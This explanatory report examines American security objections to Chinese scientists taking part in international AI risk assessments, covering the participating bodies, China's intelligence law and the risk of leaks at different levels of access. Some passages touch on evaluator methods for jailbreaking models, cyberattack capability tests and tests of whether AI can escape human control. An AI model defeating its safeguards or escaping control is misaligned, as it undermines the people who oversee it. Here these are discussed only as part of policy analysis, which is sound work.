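# US national-security concerns about Chinese scientists in international AI risk assessments

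## The assessments, their Chinese participants and the American objectors

International AI risk assessments are reports or joint tests in which experts from several countries judge the dangers of AI systems. Scientists who work in China take part in some of them, and some American politicians, officials and security analysts see this as a national-security problem for three reasons. First, the Chinese government could direct these scientists, even if they are formally independent. Second, the scientists could learn test results or methods that would help someone build more capable AI, misuse it or defeat its safeguards. Third, Beijing could use the scientists to influence what the reports contain and, through them, how governments think about regulating AI.

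Each concern depends on who picks the experts, what they get to see and who controls the text, and the three bodies differ a good deal on these points. The International AI Safety Report is an expert review of published evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) is a standing group of 40 experts that reports every year. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) links government bodies that jointly test AI models. Chinese scientists contribute to the International AI Safety Report and sit on the UN AI Panel, but China is not a member of the Network.

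### The International AI Safety Report

The review grew out of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. He and his team published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

More than 30 writers worked on the second edition. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil-society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, so no government can veto a passage. The UK government's notice on the project's procedures, *International AI Safety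 Report* (2024), allows writers to record a dissenting view.

The team works from existing research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers manage those risks. The writers make no policy recommendations. Reviewers see drafts before publication, but the drafts summarise other people's studies.

The contributor lists in the first (Bengio, 2025) and second editions of the *International AI Safety Report* show who took part from China and whether the US government was represented.

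| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| China's nominee to the advisory panel | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China nominated a member; Yi Zeng held the seat in July 2025 |
| Senior advisers from mainland universities | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | Yao and Zhang again |
| Writers at mainland or Hong Kong institutions | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI; Leila Khalatbari, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Kwan Yee Ng |
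| Mainland companies among the reviewers | Zhipu.ai | None |
| US nominee to the advisory panel | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce | None |

Yi Zeng was the only person from a Chinese institution to hold a seat that the Chinese government fills, and that seat carries no power over the text. He also works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to the contributor list in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Kwan Yee Ng helped draft both editions as one of many writers. She works for Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing.

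The US government backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The team finished writing the first in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Trump administration at first kept the American seat. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025 names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, as the US representative and Yi Zeng as China's. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November update to the first edition, still listed 30 countries on the panel. By February 2026 the US was no longer on it, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number of countries as 29. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to add their government's name to the final version.

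The Department of Commerce did not answer press questions about the reason. A protest against Chinese participation seems unlikely, because China had held its seat from the start and the Trump administration had shared the panel with a Chinese nominee for months. The US also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, which fits a broader retreat from international bodies. The practical loss was small, because neither edition represents the views of the governments that backed it, many of the 2026 writers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta reviewed the draft.

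### The UN AI Panel and the Network

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in August 2025. There were more than 2,600 candidates, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO) reviewed them. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed a list of 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against. Ukraine objected to one member, a Russian, and abstained on the whole list. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and governments don't fill seats of their own as they do on Bengio's advisory panel.

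Two of the 40 panel members are Chinese. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud-computing arm, and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since July 2023, according to his biography in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Song Haitao is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to Newpages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*, and a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to the Associated Press. His UN biography says he connects technical work with "high-level policy-making", which puts him closer to government than most academics on the list.

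The US also has two members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado, and no country has more. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. He is therefore the main link between the two projects. None of the people from Chinese institutions who worked on the International AI Safety Report sits on the UN AI Panel.

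The UN panel's task is to assess evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year, according to Minkara of the United Nations Information Center in Washington. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven subject areas, including AI science, security, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety, according to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Bengio's team had meanwhile narrowed the second International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's work. The difference in scope matters for the concern about political framing, because a government has more to dispute in a chapter on democracy or governance than in one on whether AI models help people make pathogens.

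The Network works with different material, which can include unpublished results. Its members are government institutes, including the American and British ones, whose staff test AI models and compare methods. Each government decides who works at its institute, and no outside scientist gets a seat through a UN vote or a summit invitation. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. It has no Chinese participants, although a participant could learn a sensitive finding more easily there than in the other bodies.

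### The objectors

The best-known American critics of scientific ties with China sit on the House of Representatives' Select Committee, which investigates strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Mondaq's *What to Expect From the House Select Committee on China* records that the House voted 365 to 65 to create the committee in January 2023, so well over a hundred Democrats supported it. It began with 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats.

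The founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), allows the committee to investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but not to take up bills. The committee otherwise has the authority of a standing committee, and the law firm Akin Gump (2023) lists subpoena power among its tools. Its influence comes from what it exposes and what other committees do with that information.

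Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the Select Committee until April 2024, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has chaired it since. Both favour a hard line against the Chinese government. The senior Democrat since January 2026 is Ro Khanna of California. Members of the two parties often sign letters together. But after the Democrats won the House in November 2026, Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* that the committee had generally followed the priorities of the majority that built it.

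The new majority will decide in January 2027 whether the House Select Committee on China continues. Moolenaar appealed for its renewal in a committee press release of 9 November, citing the technology competition in AI. Doshi and Wessel also want to keep it, but with a new mandate that includes realistic cooperation with Beijing on problems such as AI. The committee's position on Chinese scientists could change considerably within a few months.

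The Trump administration is the second source of objections, which it raises mainly through its diplomats at the UN. Outside government, objections come from security analysts such as those at the Vandenberg Coalition, a network of hawkish foreign-policy specialists.

### Objections to assessments and objections to collaboration

Few of these critics have attacked an AI risk assessment itself. Analysts at the Vandenberg Coalition came close in *Countering CCP Global Influence* (January 2024), where they complained that China had a leading role in the UN's AI advisory body and predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would lead the drafting of global AI standards. The body's work proved more modest. According to Minkara, its members spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions of AI. One of their recommendations led to the UN AI Panel, and the complaint about Chinese experts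 in a UN group on AI applies equally to the Panel.

The administration objected to the UN AI Panel directly. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, told the General Assembly in February 2026 that her government would not cede power over AI to international organisations open to influence from "authoritarian regimes". She did not name China in the remarks the Associated Press quoted. Her complaint, like the Vandenberg Coalition's, was about political influence, not leaks.

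No public statement by the House Select Committee on China about either the International AI Safety Report or the UN AI Panel has come to light. The closest is the committee's *Inside China's Strategy to Reshape the United Nations*, published in March 2026, about five weeks after the General Assembly appointed the Panel. *Inside China's Strategy* argues that Beijing places Chinese nationals in UN posts and can then "mobilize" them to shape decisions. It asks the State Department for a strategy against China's misuse of several channels, including "independent experts", a phrase that could cover Song and Wang. But it never mentions the UN AI Panel, and its examples are UN officials, peacekeeping troops and organisations with consultative status.

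Moolenaar raised the findings with Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, at a hearing in New York that month. The Select Committee published the exchange as *Moolenaar & Waltz Discuss China's Malign Influence at the UN* (2026). In it, Waltz named the agencies where American diplomats were most active against Chinese influence. One was the telecommunication union, which had helped to review the candidates for the UN AI Panel, but neither man mentioned the Panel.

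The Select Committee's members do not oppose AI assessment by governments. In May 2025 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, asked the Department of Commerce to give the US AI Safety Institute, the American member of the Network, a larger part in countering China's AI. Their letter, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), was a request for more knowledge of Chinese systems.

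The House Select Committee on China has written at length about research collaboration in general. In September 2024 its investigators reported that hundreds of millions of dollars in federal research money had contributed to China's technological and military progress. In December 2025 they made a similar case about research at the Department of Energy, according to the committee's list of publications. In the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), Moolenaar also accused China of trying to steal American AI models. These are all matters of research security, the effort to stop foreign governments from exploiting scientific collaboration.

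Critics who extend these findings to risk assessments need a further argument. Partners in a joint laboratory produce new knowledge that each side can take home, whereas contributors to the International AI Safety Report and members of the UN AI Panel mostly judge knowledge that is already public. In October 2024 Moolenaar called on the University of Michigan to close its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Song holds a post at that university, according to the Associated Press. This connection is a fair reason to ask about his employer and its ties to the state, but it is not evidence that he would learn anything on the UN AI Panel that his colleagues in Shanghai could not read for themselves.

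## Can the Chinese state direct the scientists who take part?

The argument that Beijing could direct Chinese scientists usually starts from the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017. The argument has four steps: the law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, an agency asks a scientist for help, the scientist cannot refuse, and the assessment suffers. Critics have the most evidence for the first step. There is no public evidence that an agency has made such a request of anyone working on the International AI Safety Report or the UN AI Panel, although both the agency and the scientist would have reason to keep one secret.

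### The National Intelligence Law

The argument rests mainly on four articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets they know about that work. Article 14 gives intelligence agencies the power to require this help, and Article 10 lets them operate abroad as well as in China, so a scientist at a UN meeting in Geneva would still be within their reach. As a safeguard, Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

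On a broad reading, these articles create a general duty to spy on request. Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese law enforcement, made an early case for a similar reading in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). Tanner argued that an earlier law on counterespionage had mainly required citizens to protect China from spies, whereas the new one required them to help China's own. The new law does not define "intelligence" and gives nobody an explicit right to refuse. People who "obstruct" intelligence work risk detention, and the law does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), goes further and claims that the Communist Party announced it would "compel its citizens and its companies to steal secrets".

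Jeremy Daum, a China-law scholar at Yale who founded the website China Law Translate, rejected that reading in 2024. He doubted that the drafters of Article 7 meant to make people gather or hand over information. The law has no penalty for simply failing to help. Article 28 punishes only obstruction, with discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, unless the conduct amounts to a crime. Demands must also comply with other Chinese laws, which may include the one on personal data. The best evidence Daum found for the meaning of "intelligence" was Article 11, which concerns foreign-linked activity that endangers China's security. Agencies that keep to that article would be doing counterintelligence rather than collecting foreign research.

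Daum is convincing on penalties, but Article 11 is a weak limit. Under Article 2, intelligence work should also inform major national decisions and protect economic development. As Tanner pointed out, Article 2 adopts Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which extends to technology. An agency could easily treat a question about foreign thinking on AI regulation as a national-security matter. The law therefore leaves room for an agency to make a request to a member of the UN AI Panel. It is much less clear whether the law provides any punishment for a member who gives a vague and useless answer.

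### Pressure outside the law

Daum himself accepted that people would find it hard to resist a direct request from security officials. Other lawyers think the statute hardly matters, because the party can get what it wants without it. Much of this debate concerned the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Its Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, argued that the law could not force Huawei to build secret access into its equipment. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that China "does not recognize any limits to government power", according to *Huawei – Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* (2019). Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, largely supported Huawei's position.

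In *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) found several lawyers who agreed with Clarke. Paul Haswell, a partner at a law firm in Hong Kong, told her that anyone who refuses the state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister". She found no public example of a company that had refused a demand for data, except by leaving China.

That record is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence about scientists than about companies. No refusals are known, perhaps because every company complied or because disputes stay private. Companies also hold customer data that officials can demand, whereas a panel member has drafts, impressions of colleagues and some influence over a text.

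Even so, the state has strong leverage over academics. Most of the Chinese participants work at public universities or state-backed institutes, where the government can affect their funding, promotion and travel. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, Carlsson (2025) concluded that the duty to help the intelligence services rests on power and custom, and that the 2017 intelligence law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. She added that officials can put pressure on people abroad through relatives or property in China, even if they hold another nationality. A rule against Chinese citizens would not cover people of other nationalities who face this pressure.

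The statute may still make a small difference. Brookings' *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (2019) describes how Xi has written the party's leadership into law, apparently because he values the legitimacy that law provides. An official who can cite Article 14 will have an easier time asking a scientist to cooperate.

A scientist in China would therefore probably give in to a serious request from a state agency. But the agency would need a reason to make one. It might want early drafts, the private views of other members or the names of foreign experts worth cultivating. These gains would be modest, since the assessment bodies mostly review published work, and China could lose its place on them if the request were exposed.

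### Secrecy laws and missing evidence

Other Chinese laws push participants in the opposite direction, towards saying too little. The definition of espionage in the Counterespionage Law, revised in 2023, now covers state secrets and any other document or data "related to national security" (China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that the law does not define this wider category. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law added "work secrets", which Carlsson describes as information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if leaked. The Data Security Law of 2021 governs the transfer of data. Even commercial data may count as a state secret, according to CNA, an American research organisation.

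A scientist who knew of an unpublished safety test at a Chinese company would therefore take a personal risk by describing it to foreign colleagues. Carlsson expects a similar effect on companies, which may avoid investigating their Chinese suppliers because they cannot predict what they will find. If scientists withheld such information, an AI assessment would have gaps in its coverage of Chinese models, and gaps are harder to spot than false claims. Reports that draw on published research are less affected, since anyone may cite what a Chinese company has already released.

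Some experts in China, for their part, fear that foreigners could use joint testing to collect intelligence on the country's leading AI companies, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.)

### Military ties between institutions

The House Select Committee on China's evidence concerns the scientists' employers more than the scientists. The committee ran its September 2024 investigation jointly with the House Committee on Education and the Workforce. Its *Summary of Select Committee Investigation into CCP Influence in American Higher Education* (2024) refers to thousands of Pentagon-funded papers that American researchers wrote with Chinese partners, and describes six case studies. One is about an AI researcher who received more than $30 million in American research funding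 and now leads Chinese efforts to build artificial general intelligence.

The investigators also examined three joint institutes in China. One was a partnership between the University of California, Berkeley, and Tsinghua University, where two of Bengio's senior advisers work. Berkeley said its researchers did only open work, and it began to give up its share in the institute. Georgia Tech closed its institute in Shenzhen, and the committee welcomed the closure. The university denied that any research or technology transfer had taken place there.

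A second report, in September 2025, covered Pentagon-funded research. According to the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), investigators found more than 1,400 publications from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners and put the funding at over $2.5 billion. About 800 of the publications involved direct collaboration with Chinese defence entities. In one example, researchers at two American universities worked on decision-making under uncertainty with colleagues at Beihang University, which has close military ties, and at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Song Haitao is a dean.

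The investigators counted publications, so a single laboratory with many joint papers can appear many times in the totals. The $2.5 billion is American funding for the projects, not money that went to China. The committee did not explain in its announcement how the investigators matched papers to grants, or whether they counted the full value of each grant. If they did, the total would include all of a large grant that supported dozens of papers, even if only one had a Chinese co-author.

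In October 2026 Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to widen its Section 1286 List, a register of foreign institutions and recruitment programmes that it regards as risks to American research. A listing can stop Pentagon-funded researchers from working with an institution. *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) proposes adding 58 universities, 62 laboratories, 22 recruitment programmes, the China Scholarship Council and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to Bengio's advisory panel, works at the academy, but it has about a hundred institutes, and the case against 14 of them does not extend to all its staff.

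Co-authorship data can show that a scientist's employer does military research, or that the scientist has worked with military colleagues. Either is a good reason to ask more questions, but neither shows that anyone gave the scientist instructions. Joint papers also don't prove a secret transfer, since their results are public. To judge whether Song or Zeng could act independently on a panel, it would help far more to know about any defence contracts, party posts or government roles they hold than about their universities' publications.

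### Bernie Sanders's invitation to Xue Lan and Yi Zeng

A dispute in April 2026 centred on government roles. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, invited Zeng and the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan to discuss AI's threat to humanity. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that they joined a panel online on 29 April, which lasted about 75 minutes and which Sanders's team livestreamed from the Capitol. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

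Both Chinese guests have advised their government. Fox News (2026) identified Xue as the chair of a national AI governance committee backed by the science ministry. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue himself mentions that he and Zeng worked together on the committee to develop principles for AI. Fox News exaggerated by calling the two men "officials", since both are academics with advisory posts. But critics were right to mention Xue's position, because the chair of a government-backed committee is more than a private scholar.

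Some critics objected to any such meeting. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussions about AI. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, complained that Sanders wanted to give China a say in how America handles the technology. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the US set the global standard.

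Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders answered that if Trump could meet Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could meet too. A week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs, the Journal said Bessent was expected to lead the American side.

The transcript contains little sign that the Chinese scientists' remarks were scripted. Xue told the audience that China's system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". Zeng warned that nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe, and he openly disagreed with Krueger about how it might treat humans. Other remarks did fit Beijing's preferences. Xue wanted the US and China to help poorer countries with AI, and he called the idea of a race between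 the two an "inaccurate narrative", a phrase that also appears in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). But Tegmark, who works in Massachusetts, was just as scornful of using competition with China as an excuse to leave AI companies alone.

A scientist may repeat a government's position because he believes it or because someone told him to, and readers can rarely tell which from a transcript. The difference mattered little at this event because the speakers saw no drafts or test results, and anyone watching could look up who employed them.

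### Suspicion by nationality

The National Intelligence Law applies to every Chinese citizen, so an argument based on the law alone would disqualify all of them, including those who have spent their careers at American universities. Some politicians come close to that position. In June 2026 two senior Republican senators urged the Trump administration to curb Chinese nationals' access to America's national laboratories (IANS, *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny*, 2026). The Select Committee has mostly targeted institutions. It proposed banning research with Chinese entities involved in military work, although it also wanted more screening of "high-risk researchers" who apply for visas (Taylor, *CCP Committee Proposes Research Security and Tech Development Initiatives*, 2023).

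The main objection to suspecting scientists because of their nationality is that it harms innocent scientists and American research. The Justice Department's China Initiative gives this objection considerable support. The department launched the programme in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but prosecutors also used it against academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese funding or positions.

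Guo, Aloe and Hao investigated the programme for MIT Technology Review in December 2021 and counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, although some cases were still open and some defendants were outside the US. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT four months later. The best-known academic convicted by a jury, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, is not of Chinese descent.

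The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias, but that he had seen no sign of bias in the department's decisions.

The damage was not limited to the defendants. For *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. The scientists chose whether to answer, so the worried ones may be overrepresented. But even if the true figures are much lower, the US risks losing many researchers it would like to keep.

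The threat is still real. In November 2021 a federal jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aviation secrets. He had approached an engineer at GE Aviation through an invitation to lecture at a Chinese university. An intelligence agency might seek the same kind of contact through an expert panel. Xu's target was an employee of an American company, not a Chinese scientist whom Beijing had sent abroad.

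Lieber's crimes included lying to investigators about his Chinese ties. Assessments could require every member, regardless of nationality, to declare funding, government posts and military work, and remove anyone who hides them. That would not expose a scientist who had secretly agreed to report to Beijing. The only real protection against this is to limit what any one member can see or change.

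## What sensitive information could leak, and through which kind of assessment?

Participants can only pass on what they have seen or heard, so the risk of a leak depends more on the type of assessment than on how many Chinese scientists take part. The risk is greatest in joint testing like the Network's, where staff could see unpublished results, the test tasks or an unreleased model.

### Four levels of access

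Suppose several governments want to find out whether an AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Testers would usually give the model hacking exercises on an isolated computer system and count how many it solved. What a rival government could gain from a participant depends on whether that person saw published literature, unpublished results, the test tasks or the model.

A rival learns almost nothing new from published literature. An expert group may save readers time by picking out the best studies, but anyone can read its report.

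Unpublished results are more valuable because they could reveal that an American model had become good at hacking before its developer announced it, or that its safeguards failed against some kinds of request. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that leaked results can point competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. But a test score doesn't explain how to build the model, and it loses much of its value once the developer releases the model and outsiders can test it.

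A rival that obtained the test tasks could train a model on the hacking exercises or use them to measure progress towards a better hacking model. Testers also use special prompts, software tools and extra training to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. The same techniques can make a model more capable outside the test. A leak of the tasks would also spoil the test, because a model trained on them may score well without having the general skill.

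The most sensitive assessments are those that give participants access to the model. A participant who can only send it questions could still look for weaknesses in its safeguards. If a participant obtained its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, a rival could run the model in secret and remove its safeguards. Joint testers can avoid this danger by leaving the weights on the developer's computers.

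Work on the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel requires only published literature, so the main risk there is that experts reveal sensitive information in conversation. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways this can happen when experts meet. They may share secrets deliberately to build trust, or give them away while discussing something else, such as which research a company is funding. Listeners can also draw conclusions from which topics experts emphasize. If American experts kept returning to AI-designed bioweapons, their Chinese colleagues might infer, rightly or wrongly, that American models had improved in biology. Company employees are the most likely to know such things, but both American members of the UN AI Panel are university professors.

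### How analysts sort topics by risk

In a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Guest and Williams assessed topics for "track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between private citizens of different countries. They judged each topic by whether discussing it could help a rival build AI with military or other harmful uses, or could reveal, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's AI already was. They left out espionage against attendees, so their list of safe topics doesn't establish that a meeting is safe.

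Guest and Williams found many topics with a low risk on both counts, including regulation, companies' safety practices and "red lines" that no developer should cross. They also accepted some technical subjects, such as detecting when an AI system behaves abnormally, because progress there does little to make models more useful. They distinguished tests of offensive abilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, from tests of the ability to escape human control. They were more willing to share methods of testing for escape, since a rival would have little use for an AI system it could not control. But they warned that these methods might help developers build better AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

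*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the think tank RAND, is more cautious about technical work. It argues that much safety knowledge is also useful for building stronger AI. A method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly can teach it democratic values or Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can be used as training material. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. RAND therefore prefers topics such as risk management, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute.

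RAND also warned that safety knowledge could speed up deployment, and compared it to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. If the Chinese armed forces could make AI somewhat more reliable, they might put it into weapons or command systems where it could still fail and start a crisis. The US once faced a similar choice about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It shared the idea with the Soviet Union but decided against helping Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep safer weapons at higher readiness.

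This is a serious argument against joint engineering, but it also applies to published safety research, which could have the same effect and which Chinese developers can read whether or not any Chinese scientist sits on a panel. RAND acknowledged that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argued that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress became much faster.

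The most detailed comparison comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered four areas:

- verification, which means ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used
- protocols, which are agreed procedures and good practices
- infrastructure, such as shared software and computers
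- evaluations, which are tests of what models can do and how safe they are

For each area, they rated four risks.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Advances a rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
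| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols were the easiest areas for rivals to work on together, but they did not advise against the other two. Their ratings are judgements. They put reviews of existing research, including the International AI Safety Report, under protocols, and noted political pressure as the danger for such reviews. Bengio, who chairs that report, co-wrote the paper, so he had an interest in the rating. The low risk rating is still reasonable, because reviewers of published research handle little secret information.

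The analysts disagree most about verification. RAND would rather avoid technical cooperation, whereas Bucknall and colleagues recommend joint technical research on verification. They accept that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and that a partner might build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. To address these risks, they propose developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

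All three analyses treat tests of hacking ability as more sensitive than tests on most other subjects. Guest and Williams would keep the details of tests for offensive abilities out of talks with rivals, while Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals test models for false or biased content instead. An assessment could therefore include Chinese scientists in some of its work but exclude them from its tests for cyberattacks and weapons.

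### The Network's founding and first tests

The Network began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards a network of government institutes. They said their steps might include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks and promoting "appropriate research security practices". China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

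Ten members launched the Network in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took part only through the EU. The US was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members planned joint tests and said they might share results from their own tests "as appropriate", which lets each institute decide what to hold back.

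In their first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public sets of questions, including maths problems for schoolchildren. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes' maths scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. The testers traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed them to be. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent. A Chinese participant would have learned something about running a test but seen no secret model or task.

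The Network's third exercise came closer to the cyberattack example. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, European and Australian testers gave two open-source models hacking tasks from two public collections. One collection had 40 professional-level tasks and the other had 79, most of them much easier for the models. The US was not listed as a participant, although the testers ran the harder set with American software.

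The testers checked which settings affected the results. Letting a model process more than about a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) hardly improved its success rate. When they removed one of its programming tools, the model usually found another way to do the task. Findings like these could help someone build a hacking agent a little more efficiently, but Seah and colleagues made them public.

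Neither exercise involved the kind of material that worries American critics most. The US and UK institutes tested an unreleased OpenAI model, o1, in 2024, but they did so as a pair, outside the Network. Thurnherr proposed keeping that separation. The two institutes would share standards and testing software with the whole Network by default, and decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods. They would generally withhold unreleased models and the results of tests on them, even though every Network member was a friendly government.

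The Network could still come to handle more sensitive information. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of ISED, a Canadian government department, argued that evaluators should keep dangerous test material from the public but could send some of it securely to trusted bodies. It names the Network's members among the possible recipients of methods for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A Chinese member with equal rights might then receive instructions for defeating the safeguards of American models. The members have not settled what to share, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed as an open question in February 2026.

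### Why China was absent

The members have never fully explained China's absence. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports several private guesses. Chinese officials may have moved too slowly to set up an institute, or held back for fear of the embarrassment of not being invited. The organisers may also have wanted only "like-minded" partners.

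The lack of an official Chinese institute probably contributed more to China's absence from the Network than its failure to sign in Seoul, since Kenya had not signed either and still became a founding member. DigiChina thought the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason. But the Network also admitted other government offices that worked on AI safety, so China could have put forward the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that already tested AI models.

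Security concerns probably played a part too. All the governments that signed in Seoul were American allies or close partners. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that existing members, especially the US, had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. Individual Chinese experts still joined some of the San Francisco meetings, according to DigiChina.

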